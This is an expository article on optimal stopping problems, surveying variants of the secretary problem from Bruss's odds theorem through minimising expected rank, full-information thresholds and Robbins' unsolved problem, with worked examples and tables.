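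Suppose a player throws a die 12 times and has to say "that was the last six" at the moment it appears. Each throw has a 1/6 chance of a six, so its odds are 1/5, and the odds of the last five throws add up to exactly 1. The player should therefore ignore the first seven throws and call the first six after that. This succeeds when the last five throws contain exactly one six, which has probability (5/6)⁵, or about 0.402. They contain no six with the same probability, and the remaining 20 per cent of the time they contain two or more, so the player calls too early. Because the odds add up to exactly 1, starting one throw earlier is just as good.

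Adding up the probabilities until they reach 1 would also have led to the last six throws, but Bruss shows that this is a coincidence. In his casino game, the player throws several dice, then one fewer each time down to a single die, and must name the last throw that contains a six. Counting back from the end, the odds for the last three throws are 1/5, 11/25 and 91/125. These add up to 1.368, so the player should start with the third throw from the end and wins 45.8 per cent of the time. The probabilities don't add up to 1 until the fourth throw from the end, and a player who started there would win 39.4 per cent of the time.

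The theorem also gives a short solution to a variant with group interviews, which Hsiau and Yang had solved by working backwards. The employer sees applicants in groups and can choose anyone from the present group before moving on. The event is that a group contains the best applicant so far, and its odds are the size of the group divided by the number of applicants seen before it. If ten applicants come in five pairs, the odds of the last three pairs are 2/8, 2/6 and 2/4, which add up to 1.083, so the employer should reject the first two pairs. The success probability is 0.433, compared with 0.399 for interviewing the ten one at a time, and is the same as for five applicants interviewed one at a time.

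The recipe isn't exact for every target. If the aim is to stop on the second-to-last event, the best rule still has a single starting point, but adding up the odds until they reach 2 finds it only approximately. With the die, the odds reach 2 ten throws from the end, and starting there wins 29.1 per cent of the time, while starting eleven throws from the end wins 29.6 per cent.

### How low the success probability can go

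The value 1/e appears in many variants of the secretary problem, and Bruss argued that it has little to do with how often records occur. When many unlikely events remain, the odds of each are close to its probability, so the rule starts, where the remaining odds add up to 1, with about one more event expected. The number of events still to come then roughly follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and with an average of one, the chance of exactly one event is 1/e.

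Bruss first proved that the success probability is always greater than R × e^(−R), where R is the sum of the odds from step s on. R can be well above 1, which weakens this bound. For ten options, R is 1.329 and the bound is only 0.352. In *A Note on Bounds for the Odds Theorem of Optimal Stopping*, Bruss (2003) proved that the success probability is above 1/e whenever the odds of all the events add up to at least 1. No higher bound holds for every such problem, because the success probability in the secretary problem approaches 1/e as the number of options grows.

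The chance of success can fall below 1/e, about 36.8 per cent, when the odds add up to less than 1. In three throws of a die, for example, the odds of a six add up to 0.6. A player trying to stop on the last six can do no better than call the first one, which is right 34.7 per cent of the time.

For a fixed number of events, the lowest possible success probability is a little higher. Allaart and Islas (2015) found it in *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence*, which studies searches where each value comes from a known distribution. As Kabaeva and colleagues restate it, if the odds of n events add up to at least 1, the success probability is at least (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ. The probability is lowest when every event has probability 1/(n + 1), as in the example of five throws of a die, so no set of five events whose odds add up to at least 1 gives a chance below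 about 0.402.

For the game with 12 throws, this bound gives 0.383, because it counts the seven throws that the player ignores. In 2025, Kabaeva and colleagues proved bounds that depend on the number of steps from s to the end, and for 12 throws these give the exact answer, 0.402. They also proved that the success probability cannot exceed R/(1 + R), which is 0.5 for the die and 0.571 for ten options, well above the true figures. This upper bound is exact only when a single event accounts for all the odds, as when someone has one coin toss left and wins if it lands heads.

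### Applicants in pairs and in two pools

These proofs are short because of independence and the monotone property, but small changes to the secretary problem can remove these properties. Two recent papers show how much depends on the details of the problem.

In *A Double Secretary Problem*, Hsiau and Lin (2025) consider 2n applicants, two at each of n levels of ability. The applicants arrive in random order, and the manager wins by hiring either of the two best. The manager can tell when an applicant has the same ability as an earlier one.

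The manager should never hire the first of a pair. The other one is certain to come later and is just as good, so waiting for it costs nothing and shows whether anyone better appears in the meantime. The moments that count are therefore those when the second member of the leading pair arrives. If i levels of ability have appeared by then, the chance that the top level is among them is i/n. Hsiau and Lin compared this with the worth of waiting for the next such moment and found that the manager should stop when

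2n/i + [1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)] ≤ 5

The left side falls as i grows, and the number of levels seen never goes down, so the problem is monotone and looking one step ahead is optimal. Other mathematicians had already solved the problem by different methods, but Dynkin's idea of counting only the moments when stopping makes sense gives a direct proof.

With many applicants, the manager should start accepting when about 47 per cent of the levels have appeared. Because each level has two chances to appear, this happens after about 27 per cent of the interviews. The success probability is about 0.768, more than twice that of the ordinary problem. With ten levels and twenty applicants, it is about 0.786.

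Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates*, studied a case that looks similar but is much harder. Two pools of N options each are mixed in random order, and the searcher can compare options only within a pool. For example, an employer might interview accountants and musicians for one post and be content with the best of either. Success again means taking one of two winning options, but now the searcher learns nothing about one pool from seeing an option in the other.

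Early in this search, a searcher who looks ahead only to the next record can stop too soon. Suppose each pool has four options, and the first two to arrive are both from the first pool, with the second better than the first. Taking the second wins with probability 2/4, or 0.5. If the searcher continues, the next record will probably be the first option from the other pool, which is a record only because nothing from that pool came before it and is the best of its pool with probability 1/4. Continuing and taking the next record wins with probability only 0.314, so someone who looks one step ahead would stop. But the searcher can pass over that record, and continuing with the best decisions afterwards wins with probability 0.622.

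The problem is therefore not monotone, because the searcher can face a record that looks worth taking, then one that clearly isn't, then another that is. Ramsey and colleagues found the best rule by backward induction instead. They had to calculate the value of continuing for every combination of numbers seen from the two pools, since the chance that the next option is a record depends on both numbers. With four options in each pool, the searcher should take a record if it is the third or later option seen from its own pool, or the second if every option in the other pool has already been seen.

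In general, the searcher should reject everything at first, then take a record only if it comes from the pool that has appeared more often, and finally take any record. When the two pools have appeared equally often, the searcher should take a record only if more than half of each pool has appeared. This holds in the computed solutions for every pool size from 2 to 20 and for several larger sizes up to 1,000.

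Late in the search, looking one step ahead works again. Ramsey and colleagues proved that once taking a record from either pool is at least as good as waiting for exactly one more record, this remains true until the end. From then on the problem is monotone, so the searcher needs no table. The best rule's probability of winning is 54.6 per cent with ten options in each pool and 50.5 per cent with a hundred, and it falls towards one half as the pools grow.

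## Is picking the single best the right aim?

The look-then-leap rule is optimal when the aim is to pick the single best applicant, which means treating the second best of 100 like the worst. Freeman's review credits Lindley with calling this aim "nothing but the best" and objects that it is unrealistic. *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs* (Bearden, 2006) gives the example of a trader who hopes to sell an asset at its highest price over some period. She would hardly consider a price just below the peak worthless.

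### What the 37 per cent rule delivers on average

Suppose the searcher must take the last option if they have not chosen one earlier. Bajnok and Semov (2015), in *The "Thirty-seven Percent Rule" and the Secretary Problem with Relative Ranks*, worked out the average final rank of the option taken, where rank 1 is the best. If the searcher rejects the first k of n options, it is

**(n + 1)/2 × [1/(k + 1) + k/n]**

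With 100 options and a cutoff of 37, the chosen option's average rank is 20.0. A random pick would average 50.5, so the rule helps, but twentieth place is a poor result for someone who saw most of the options.

The poor average rank comes almost entirely from searches that run to the end. In 63 per cent of searches the searcher takes a record, whose final rank averages about 1.8. In the other 37 per cent the searcher ends with the last option, whose rank averages 51, and these searches contribute 18.9 of the 20 places in the overall average rank.

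The average rank of the chosen option also gets worse as the list gets longer, because it stays at about 18 per cent of n. With a million options, the 37 per cent rule picks one ranked about 184,000th on average.

A much shorter looking phase does better. Skipping only 9 of 100 options gives an average rank of 9.6. The records the searcher takes are worse, with an average rank of about 5.5, but only 9 per cent of searches now end with the last option. For n options, the cutoff that minimizes the average rank is about √n − 1, which gives an average rank of about √n.

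Bajnok and Semov also tried a lower baseline, where the searcher takes the first option that beats, say, the fourth best of the looking phase rather than the best. With 100 options and the usual cutoff of 37, their formula gives an average rank of 6.2 instead of 20.0. For long searches, they found that the best cutoff with this kind of baseline is again about n/e, but the average rank grows only like the logarithm of n. With a million options, it is about 19.

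### Standards that loosen as the search runs on

Even a lower baseline stays fixed after the looking phase. In Lindley's 1961 paper, the searcher sees relative ranks and wants the smallest average final rank. The best rule for this aim uses a standard that changes as the search goes on.

The searcher first needs to know what a relative rank is worth. Suppose an option in place k ranks s-th among those seen so far. Each later option is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps above, between and below the options already seen, so it beats this one with probability s/(k + 1). Adding the n − k later options gives an expected final rank of

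**s × (n + 1)/(k + 1)**

With ten options, the second best of the first five can expect to finish at 2 × 11/6, or about 3.67. The searcher compares this figure with the expected result of going on, which backward induction supplies. A searcher who reaches the tenth option must take it, and its average rank is 5.5. The ninth option is therefore worth taking if its expected final rank is 5.5 or better, and so on back to the start:

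| Place | Expected final rank from going on | Relative ranks worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.56 | none |
| 4 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 1 or 2 |
| 7 | 3.59 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 4.28 | 1 to 3 |
| 9 | 5.50 | 1 to 5 |
| 10 | – | any |

The expected result is 2.56, compared with 3.03 for the classic rule with a cutoff of three. The looking phase is the same length in both, so the whole gain comes from accepting an option that is only the second best so far from the sixth place on, and worse options later.

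Lindley could calculate this rule for any given n but could not find what happens as n grows. Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and colleagues (1964), in *Optimal selection based on relative rank (the "secretary problem")*, solved that problem. The expected rank rises with n, but never above

3^(1/2) × 2^(1/3) × (5/3)^(1/4) × … ≈ 3.8695

The factors are (1 + 2/j) to the power 1/(j + 1), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A searcher who sees a million options in random order, cannot go back to earlier ones, and does not know beforehand what a good one looks like can expect to end with one of the best four or so.

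The same product gives the cutoffs. After a share x of a long search, a record has an expected final rank of 1/x. Taking it becomes worthwhile when 1/x falls to 3.8695, which happens after 25.8 per cent of the options. Multiplying that share by the factors of the product, one after another, gives the points at which the searcher should start accepting second bests, third bests and so on. Demers lists the first six, and his formulas also give the chance that the searcher gets that far without having chosen:

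| Share of options seen | Take an option if it is among the best … so far | Chance of still searching |
|---|---|---|
| 25.8% | 1 | 100% |
| 44.8% | 2 | 58% |
| 56.4% | 3 | 36% |
| 64.1% | 4 | 25% |
| 69.5% | 5 | 18% |
| 73.5% | 6 | 14% |

On average, the searcher sees about half the options.

The result does not get worse as the list gets longer. A record at the halfway point has an expected final rank of about 2 whether there are a hundred options or a million, because on average one better option is still to come. The expected number of acceptable options between two cutoffs does not depend on n either. The option in place k is among the best two so far with probability 2/k, and adding these probabilities between the 44.8 and 56.4 per cent marks gives about 0.46 for any long search. So the chances in the table hold for every large n.

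Only the penalty for reaching the last option grows with n, because that option's average rank is (n + 1)/2. Krieger and Samuel-Cahn (2009), in *The Secretary Problem of Minimizing the Expected Rank*, point out that the chance of ending among the last few options must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The loosening standards achieve this because very few searches reach the end without finding an option that meets them. With two options left to come, the searcher should take anything in roughly the best three-eighths of those seen, and with one left, anything in the better half.

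The average final ranks under the three approaches are:

| Number of options | 37 per cent rule | Best single cutoff, records only | Loosening standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 31 | 3.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 184,000 | 1,000 | 3.87 |

Calculating the exact rule for a long list takes some work, so Krieger and Samuel-Cahn looked for a simpler one. Their rule accepts the option in place i if its relative rank is no more than 2.4 × i/(n + 1 − i), which is roughly 2.4 times the number of options seen divided by the number left. Halfway through, it accepts any option among the best two so far, and three-quarters of the way through, any among the best seven. In a long search, the average rank of the chosen option is 3.93, only slightly worse than the optimum.

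They also measured how much worse the searcher does when required to make a choice. If the searcher may end up with nothing in one search out of twenty, a version of the simple rule improves the average rank of the options chosen from 3.93 to 2.99. Allowing one failure in a hundred improves it to 3.50. A searcher with a tolerable fallback, such as readvertising the post, can therefore be noticeably pickier.

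All this assumes that the searcher sees only ranks. When the searcher also sees values from a known distribution, minimising the average rank becomes Robbins' problem. In *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss*, Gnedin and Carreira (2026) expect this problem to have no closed-form solution.

### One of the best few

Gusein-Zade's problem falls between accepting only the best option and caring about every rank. The goal is to get any one of the best m options. In the simplest case, his princess is content with either of the two best princes.

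With nine princes and m = 2, she should reject the first three, accept only a record from the fourth to the sixth, and accept a record or a second best so far from the seventh on. If the third prince is a record, he is one of the best two overall with probability 0.583, but going on succeeds with probability 0.647, so she rejects him. If the fourth is a record, accepting him succeeds with probability 0.722 and going on with 0.622, so she accepts him. If the sixth is the second best so far, accepting him succeeds with probability 0.417 and going on with 0.5, so she rejects him. If the seventh is the second best so far, the probabilities are 0.583 and 0.389, so she accepts him. Overall she succeeds 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent if only the best of the nine will do.

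For long searches, the two cutoffs approach 34.7 and 66.7 per cent. At the later cutoff, taking the second best option so far and waiting are equally likely to succeed. After a share x of the search, the second best so far is the second best overall with probability x², since both of the top two must already have appeared. A searcher who instead waits for the next option that ranks first or second so far wins with probability 2x(1 − x). These probabilities are equal when x = 2/3.

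A record at share x is one of the best two unless both of them are still to come, so stopping on it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)². At the earlier cutoff, x = 0.347, this probability is 0.574. Stopping on a record and going on are equally good there, and the rule never stops sooner, so 0.574 is also the rule's overall probability of success. The 37 per cent rule ends with one of the best two about half the time, so changing the rule to suit the new aim adds about seven percentage points.

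Freeman reports that Frank and Samuels proved in 1980 that the same pattern holds for every m, with a success probability of 1 − (1 − x)^m, where x is the first cutoff. For the best three, the cutoffs are 33.7, 58.7 and 77.5 per cent, and the success probability is 70.8 per cent. For the best ten, the looking phase is still 31.3 per cent of the search, and the success probability is nearly 98 per cent. The first cutoff tends to about 28.3 per cent as m grows, so even a very lenient searcher should use more than a quarter of a long search for looking. The search also ends sooner after the looking phase as m grows. A searcher who wants the best sees 74 per cent of the options on average, and one who will accept any of the best ten sees 54.5 per cent. For very large m, the search stops almost as soon as the looking phase is over.

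Mucci proved in 1973 that for any payoff that never rises as the final rank gets worse, the best rule is to reject everyone at first, then accept only a candidate who is the best so far, then also one who is the second best so far, and so on. Gusein-Zade gives the example of a princess who values the best prince at 1,000 points, the second best at 500 and the third at 330. Her cutoffs would differ from those above, but she would lower her standards in the same order.

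### Aiming for exactly second best

The pattern does not hold when a worse option can be worth more than a better one. In the postdoc problem, which Demers traces to Robert Vanderbei, a university wants only the second-best applicant because the best will get an offer from Harvard and accept it.

The best rule is to reject the first half and then take the next applicant who ranks second among those seen so far. With a cutoff of c out of n, the success probability is

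c(n − c)/(n(n − 1))

This probability is largest when c is half of n, or as close to half as possible. With 100 applicants, the maximum is 25.3 per cent. For odd n, *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) gives the exact maximum as (n + 1)/(4n), a result of Rose from 1982. The maximum tends to 1/4 as n grows.

The second best applicant is harder to pick than the best because it is harder to recognise. The best always ranks first among those seen so far when it arrives. The second best ranks second on arrival only if the best has already come, which happens half the time. Otherwise it ranks first, as the best would, and the university lets it go. Half of all searches run to the last applicant. Rose also proved that the chance of picking the median applicant falls to zero as n grows.

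### When the reward is the option's value

Bearden kept more of the classic set-up than Lindley did. His searcher learns only whether each option is the best so far, and must take the last one if they reach it. But the payoff is the value of the option taken, and the values are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

A record in place t is the largest of t such draws, so its expected value is t/(t + 1). After rejecting the first k options, the searcher stops on a record in place t with probability k/(t(t − 1)), and an option taken by default at the end is worth 0.5 on average. Adding up over all places gives an expected payoff of

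**1 − 1/(2(k + 1)) − k/(2n)**

This is largest when k + 1 = √n. With 100 options, the searcher should skip 9 and take the next record:

- Skipping 9 yields 1 − 0.050 − 0.045 = 0.905.
- Skipping 37 yields 1 − 0.013 − 0.185 = 0.802.

Bearden admitted that he had no "dinner table explanation" of the square root, but the two losses in the formula come close to providing one. If the searcher looks at k options before choosing, the best of them falls short of 1 by 1/(k + 1) on average, and the next record halves that gap. This loss shrinks quickly at first, and the best of the first nine or ten options averages about 0.9. But each extra option the searcher looks at adds 1/n to the chance that the best one is gone, in which case the searcher ends with a middling option and loses about 0.5. The two losses balance when k is √n.

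The cutoff of √n − 1 also gave the lowest average rank for a searcher who takes only records, because minimizing average rank maximizes average value when values are uniform. An option of final rank R among n is then worth 1 − R/(n + 1) on average. Among 100 options, an average rank of 9.6 corresponds to a value of 0.905, and one of 20.0 to 0.802. Bearden's searcher, who sees only records, does worse than one who sees full relative ranks and uses Lindley's rule, which gives an average rank of 3.60, worth 0.964.

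The classic aim looks especially bad when values are uniform, because the tenth best of 100 options is then worth only about 0.09 less than the best. If the best option were worth many times more than any other, as the one great success in a set of investments can be, maximising the average value would be nearly the same as maximising the chance of getting the best, and a long looking phase would make sense again. Bearden thought his payoff was more natural than the classic one, and wondered whether the classic payoff explained why participants in experiments stop early.

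### How the aim changes the looking phase

Demers collected results for several other payoffs, which fill out the range. In Sakaguchi's version of the marriage problem, the searcher gains 1 for marrying the best candidate, loses 1 for marrying anyone else and gets 0 for staying single. In another version, seeing each option costs 1/n, so that looking at all of them would cost as much as the best one is worth. The looking phases for long searches, from longest to shortest, are:

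| Aim | Share of options to reject first |
|---|---|
| The best, with a penalty for a wrong choice | 60.7% |
| Exactly the second best | 50% |
| The best | 36.8% |
| Either of the best two | 34.7% |
| One of the best ten | 31.3% |
| The lowest average rank | 25.8% |
| The best, with a cost of 1/n for each option seen | 20.3% |
| The highest average value, taking only records | about 1/√n |

For aims that reward good options, the length of the looking phase depends mainly on whether it is worse to settle too soon or to find nothing acceptable afterwards. In Sakaguchi's version, only marrying the wrong person counts as a failure, so the searcher looks for a very long time, staying single in 61 per cent of searches and marrying the wrong person in 9 per cent. Bearden's searcher loses little by taking a slightly inferior option but a lot by reaching the end of the search, so a short looking phase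 is enough.

A penalty for delay can shorten the looking phase even more. Freeman reports a result of Rasmussen and Pliska for a searcher who wants the best option but whose reward shrinks by a fixed proportion with each option seen. The looking phase then has an upper limit, however long the list is. If the reward shrinks by 1 per cent each time, the limit is about 43 options, even in a list of a million.

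In *An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem*, Zhao (2019) distinguishes between two kinds of aim. If only the few best options count, the looking phase should grow in proportion to n. If the aim is a low average rank, it should grow with the square root of n, a result he cites from Bearden. But the square root also depends on the searcher accepting only records, meaning options better than all earlier ones. Lindley's searcher also wants a low average rank, but should still reject about the first quarter of the options, because a long looking phase is much less risky for someone who can lower the standard later.

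## What changes when the searcher knows what is on offer?

With every rule so far, the searcher has used the early options to learn what a good one looks like, but sometimes the searcher already knows. For example, someone selling a common model of car can look up what buyers have paid for others like it. A searcher who sees the value of each option and knows how often each value occurs can calculate a threshold before the search begins.

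The examples below use values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. This doesn't limit the results for aims that depend only on rank, because any continuous scale can be converted to percentiles. A value of 0.9 means that the option is better than 90 per cent of what is on offer. If the searcher receives the value itself, the results can depend on the assumption of an even spread.

### Moser's falling standard

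In 1956, Leo Moser revived Cayley's lottery, replacing the tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The searcher sees the numbers one at a time, keeps one and receives its value, and must accept the last after rejecting all the others. The aim is to get the highest value on average.

The last number is worth 0.5 on average, so with one option to come the searcher should keep anything above 0.5. That happens half the time, and the number kept then averages 0.75. The other half of the time the searcher goes on and expects 0.5. A search with two options left is therefore worth 0.625, which becomes the standard when two are still to come. In general, if V is the worth of the options still to come, adding one more option makes the search worth

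**(1 + V²)/2**

because the searcher keeps the extra option with probability 1 − V, in which case it averages (1 + V)/2, and otherwise goes on and expects V. With three options to come, the standard is (1 + 0.625²)/2, or about 0.695.

The searcher's standard is the value of continuing the search, which falls with each rejection because fewer options remain. With 99 options to come, the searcher can refuse a 0.95, but with only one to come, accepting a 0.55 is better than gambling on it.

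The searcher does not need a looking phase. The values are independent, so the searcher cannot use those already seen to predict the rest, and needs to know only the current value and the number of options left. With ten options, the searcher should accept the first if it is above 0.850, which happens 15 per cent of the time.

Gnedin's *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) treats the same problem with low numbers as the good ones, which makes the pattern for long searches easier to see. The searcher's choice falls short of a perfect 1 by about 2/n on average, twice the shortfall of the best of the n options. With 100 options, the searcher can expect about 0.981, compared with 0.964 for Lindley's searcher, who sees only ranks, and 0.905 for Bearden's, who takes only records. The chance of still searching after a share t of a long list is (1 − t)², so half of all searches end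 within the first 29 per cent of the options, and the average search ends after a third.

Gnedin's new result covers searches in which values can tie. Suppose the searcher sees n whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to n, and wants to accept a low one. For large n, the accepted number averages about 2.513, compared with 2 when the numbers come from a continuous scale of the same length. Gnedin was surprised to find that rescaling time turns the best rule for this search into the known rule for Lindley's problem, where the aim is the lowest average rank.

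### When each look has a price

In Moser's search, the options run out. In many real searches they do not, and what stops the searcher is the cost of looking. The economist John McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, studied a worker who knows the distribution of wages and pays a fixed cost for each new offer. The worker should accept the first offer at or above a reservation value z, which solves

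**cost of one more look = average of max(X − z, 0)**

where X is the value of the next offer. The right side is the amount by which one more offer can be expected to improve on z, counting offers below z as no improvement. At the reservation value, the expected gain exactly pays for the look.

If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the right side is (1 − z)²/2. With a cost of 0.02 per look, z is 0.8. The searcher then accepts one offer in five, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.9, leaving 0.8 after costs, which equals the reservation value. If each look cost 0.08, the searcher should accept anything above 0.6.

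Unlike Moser's standard, this one does not fall, because after each rejection the searcher faces the same distribution, cost and endless supply as before.

Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, let the options differ in ways the searcher knows in advance. In his problem, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with its own known distribution of prizes and its own cost of opening. She may open them in any order, stop when she likes and keep the best prize from any box she has opened. Weitzman proved that she should calculate each box's reservation value separately, using the same equation, and open the boxes in descending order of that value. She should stop when her best prize is worth at least the reservation value of every box still closed.

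Pandora should sometimes open a box with a lower average profit first. Suppose a safe box costs £5 to open and holds £50 or £70 with equal probability, while a risky box costs £20 and holds £200 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The safe box has an average profit of £55 and the risky box only £20, but their reservation values are £60 and £100, so Pandora should open the risky box first. If she finds £200, she stops and saves the cost of opening the safe box. This plan is worth £64 on average, compared with £63 for opening the safe box and then the risky one, and £55 for opening only the safe box. A box with a chance of a large prize can have a high reservation value despite a low average profit, because a bad outcome costs Pandora only the price of opening it.

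### Holding out for the best

In the full-information problem, the aim is again to get the single best option, but the searcher sees values drawn from a known distribution. Gilbert and Mosteller worked out this case in their 1966 paper.

Suppose there are two options, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A searcher who learns only their ranks picks the better one half the time. If the searcher sees the values and knows how they are distributed, the best rule is to keep the first option if it is above 0.5 and otherwise take the second, which picks the better one three times in four.

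In a longer search, the searcher should still take only records, but a record must also clear a threshold that depends on how many options remain. Suppose a record has value x and m options are still to come. Taking it wins if all m are worse, which has probability x^m. The alternative is to reject it and take the next option that beats it. If j later options are better than x, the first of them to arrive is the best of them with probability 1/j. The threshold is the value of x at which the two plans are equally good:

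**x^m = the sum, for j from 1 to m, of (1/j) × [the chance that exactly j of the m later options beat x]**

With two options to come, the equation becomes x² = 2x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2, and the threshold is 0.690. Comparing only these two plans is enough because the problem is monotone. Any later record will have a higher value and fewer options after it. If the present record is worth taking, later ones will be too.

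The thresholds for a search among ten options are as follows, with Moser's for comparison:

| Options still to come | Moser: keep any value above | Best only: take a record above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.850 | 0.916 |
| 8 | 0.836 | 0.906 |
| 7 | 0.820 | 0.894 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | anything | any record |

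Both standards fall, but the searcher who wants only the best is pickier until one option remains.

For long searches, the thresholds follow a hyperbola, which Gnedin and Carreira (2026) explain in *The Memoryless Best-Choice Problem* by counting the better options the searcher should expect later. If a record falls short of 1 by a small amount d and m options are still to come, about m × d of them should beat it. The searcher should take the record if this number is at most c = 0.804, so the permitted shortfall is 0.804/m. With 1,000 options to come, a record must be in the top 0.08 per cent of the distribution, and with 100 to come, in the top 0.8 per cent.

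The constant comes from the same comparison as before. When the expected number of better options is c, taking the record wins with probability e^(−c), or about 0.447. Waiting for the next record wins with the same probability when

c + c²/(2 × 2!) + c³/(3 × 3!) + … = 1

The success probability of the whole rule approaches

**e^(−c) + (e^c − 1 − c) × E(c) ≈ 0.580**

where E(c) is the area under the curve e^(−t)/t from c onwards. So knowing the distribution raises the chance of getting the best of many options from 36.8 to 58.0 per cent. With 100 options it is 58.3 per cent, compared with 37.1.

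The two kinds of failure also occur in different proportions. About 20 per cent of long searches end without a choice, compared with 37 per cent under the look-then-leap rule. In another 22 per cent, the searcher takes a record that a later option beats. The searcher sees 58 per cent of the options on average, which is also the chance of success. Gnedin and Carreira prove that these two quantities are equal under the best rule.

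Much of the gain comes from being able to take early options, which a look-then-leap searcher always rejects. If the best option comes first, that searcher always loses it, while the full-information searcher takes it 55 per cent of the time. If the best option comes last, the full-information searcher takes it 45 per cent of the time.

### How close simple rules come

To follow the best rule, the searcher has to remember the highest value so far and look up a new threshold at each step. Gnedin and Carreira asked how much of the 58 per cent survives if the searcher does less. These are the limits for long searches:

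| What the searcher uses | Chance of getting the best |
|---|---|
| Present value, options left and best value so far | 0.580 |
| Present value and options left | 0.562 |
| Present value only, with one fixed threshold | 0.517 |
| Relative ranks only | 0.368 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to use. The searcher takes the first option in the top 1.5/n of the distribution, which with 100 options means anything above about the 98.5th percentile. On average, 1.5 options in the whole list are that good. If exactly one is, the searcher is certain to get the best option, and if two are, the chance is one half. The main risk is that none is good enough, which happens 22 per cent of the time. Even so, this searcher does much better than one who sees only ranks and follows the best possible strategy.

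Letting the threshold fall adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of winning, and remembering the best value so far adds only another 1.8. A searcher without that memory sometimes accepts an option worse than one already rejected, and so is certain to lose. With three options, a searcher without memory does best with thresholds of 0.673 and then 0.545, and wins 67.98 per cent of the time. A searcher with memory does best with 0.690 and then 0.5, and wins 68.42 per cent of the time.

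The forgetful searcher has a realistic counterpart. Enns had earlier studied a searcher who never sees the values but can set a pass mark for each option and learn whether the option passed. Gnedin and Carreira proved that the two searchers face the same problem. An employer who gives each candidate a pass-or-fail test, and can make the test easier as time runs out, can therefore hire the best of a long list of applicants about 56 per cent of the time.

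Knowing the distribution helps just as clearly when the searcher would accept any of the best few options. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026), in *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, worked out the best rule for this aim and calculated how often it succeeds. With 1,000 options, the searcher gets one of the best two 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent using ranks alone. For one of the best five, the figures are 97.6 and 86.1 per cent.

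The exact rule is complicated because the searcher must keep track of several earlier values. But in their later paper on rank-dependent losses, Gnedin and Carreira found that a rule with two constants does nearly as well when the goal is to get one of the best two options. The searcher takes the best option so far if the expected number of better ones still to come is at most 1.127, and takes the second best so far if that number is at most 0.744. This rule fails 19.97 per cent of the time, compared with 19.95 per cent for the exact rule.

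### Robbins' problem

The remaining question is how low a searcher can keep the average rank when they see the values and know their distribution. A searcher who sees only ranks can keep it below 3.87, however long the list.

Herbert Robbins, one of the mathematicians who found the 3.87, put this question to a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in June 1990. According to Bruss (2005), in *What is known about Robbins' problem?*, Robbins introduced it by saying, "I should like to see this problem solved before I die". He let slip that the answer was not far from 2 but would say no more. Bruss later wrote to ask what he knew but got no reply. The problem was still unsolved when Robbins died in 2001.

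Bruss sets it beside its three relatives, which all have exact solutions for long searches:

| Aim | Ranks only | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the best | 0.368 | 0.580 |
| Lowest average rank | 3.87 | unknown |

The problem is difficult because the best rule depends on every value the searcher has seen. For example, when only one option is still to come, a searcher who rejects the present one must take the last. Each option already seen beats the last one with a probability equal to its own value, so the last option's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of all the values so far.

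Take a search among four options in which the third has value 0.5 and is the second best so far. Taking it gives an expected rank of 2.5, since the last option has an even chance of beating it. Whether that is good enough depends on the other two:

- If the earlier values were 0.6 and 0.45, going on gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 2.55, so the searcher should take the third option.
- If they were 0.6 and 0.05, going on gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 2.15, so the searcher should reject it.

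In both cases, the present option has the same value and relative rank, and the best earlier option is the same. Only the value of the worst earlier option differs. An option worth 0.05 will almost certainly rank below the last one, but an option worth 0.45 may well rank above it.

In Moser's search, the searcher only has to keep track of the number of options left. In the full-information problem, the searcher also needs the highest value so far. Here the searcher needs every value seen so far, all 50 of them after 50 options, although their order does not matter. Backward induction still works in principle, but the table would need a row for every possible collection of values.

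Dendievel and Swan (2016), in *One step further*, solved the problem exactly for four options, and nobody has an exact solution for five. Their solution gives an average rank of about 1.493. Even with four options, the regions of values in which the searcher should stop have no simple shape.

### Bounds on the limit

The best achievable average rank rises with the number of options. Bruss proves this by supposing that the searcher is told the worst value in advance. The searcher can then ignore that option, which leaves an ordinary search with one option fewer. Extra knowledge cannot hurt, so the shorter search must be at least as good as the longer one. Since the best average rank also never exceeds 3.87, it must approach a limit as the number of options grows.

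Any rule whose result we can calculate gives an upper bound on this limit. High values nearly always have good ranks, with a correlation of about 0.99 among 100 options, so a searcher who aims for a high value should do well. In 1993, Bruss and Ferguson tried a rule much like Moser's. With m options still to come, the searcher accepts any value of at least 1 − 2/(m + 2) and ignores earlier values. The average rank is never worse than 7/3, or about 2.333. In 1996, David Assaf and Ester Samuel-Cahn improved this to 2.3318 by replacing both 2s with 1.947. They also proved that the best rule that ignores earlier values has a limiting average rank between 2.295 and 2.3267.

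We can get a lower bound on the average rank by solving a problem that is easier for the searcher. Suppose every option except the best counts as second best. The searcher's average score is then 2 minus the chance of getting the best, or 2 − 0.580 = 1.420, and the real average rank must be higher. Bruss and Ferguson refined this by letting the penalty for better options already seen grow up to a cap. Raising the cap from one to five gave lower bounds of 1.462, 1.658, 1.782, 1.860 and 1.908. Each step makes the calculation far larger, and they stopped at five.

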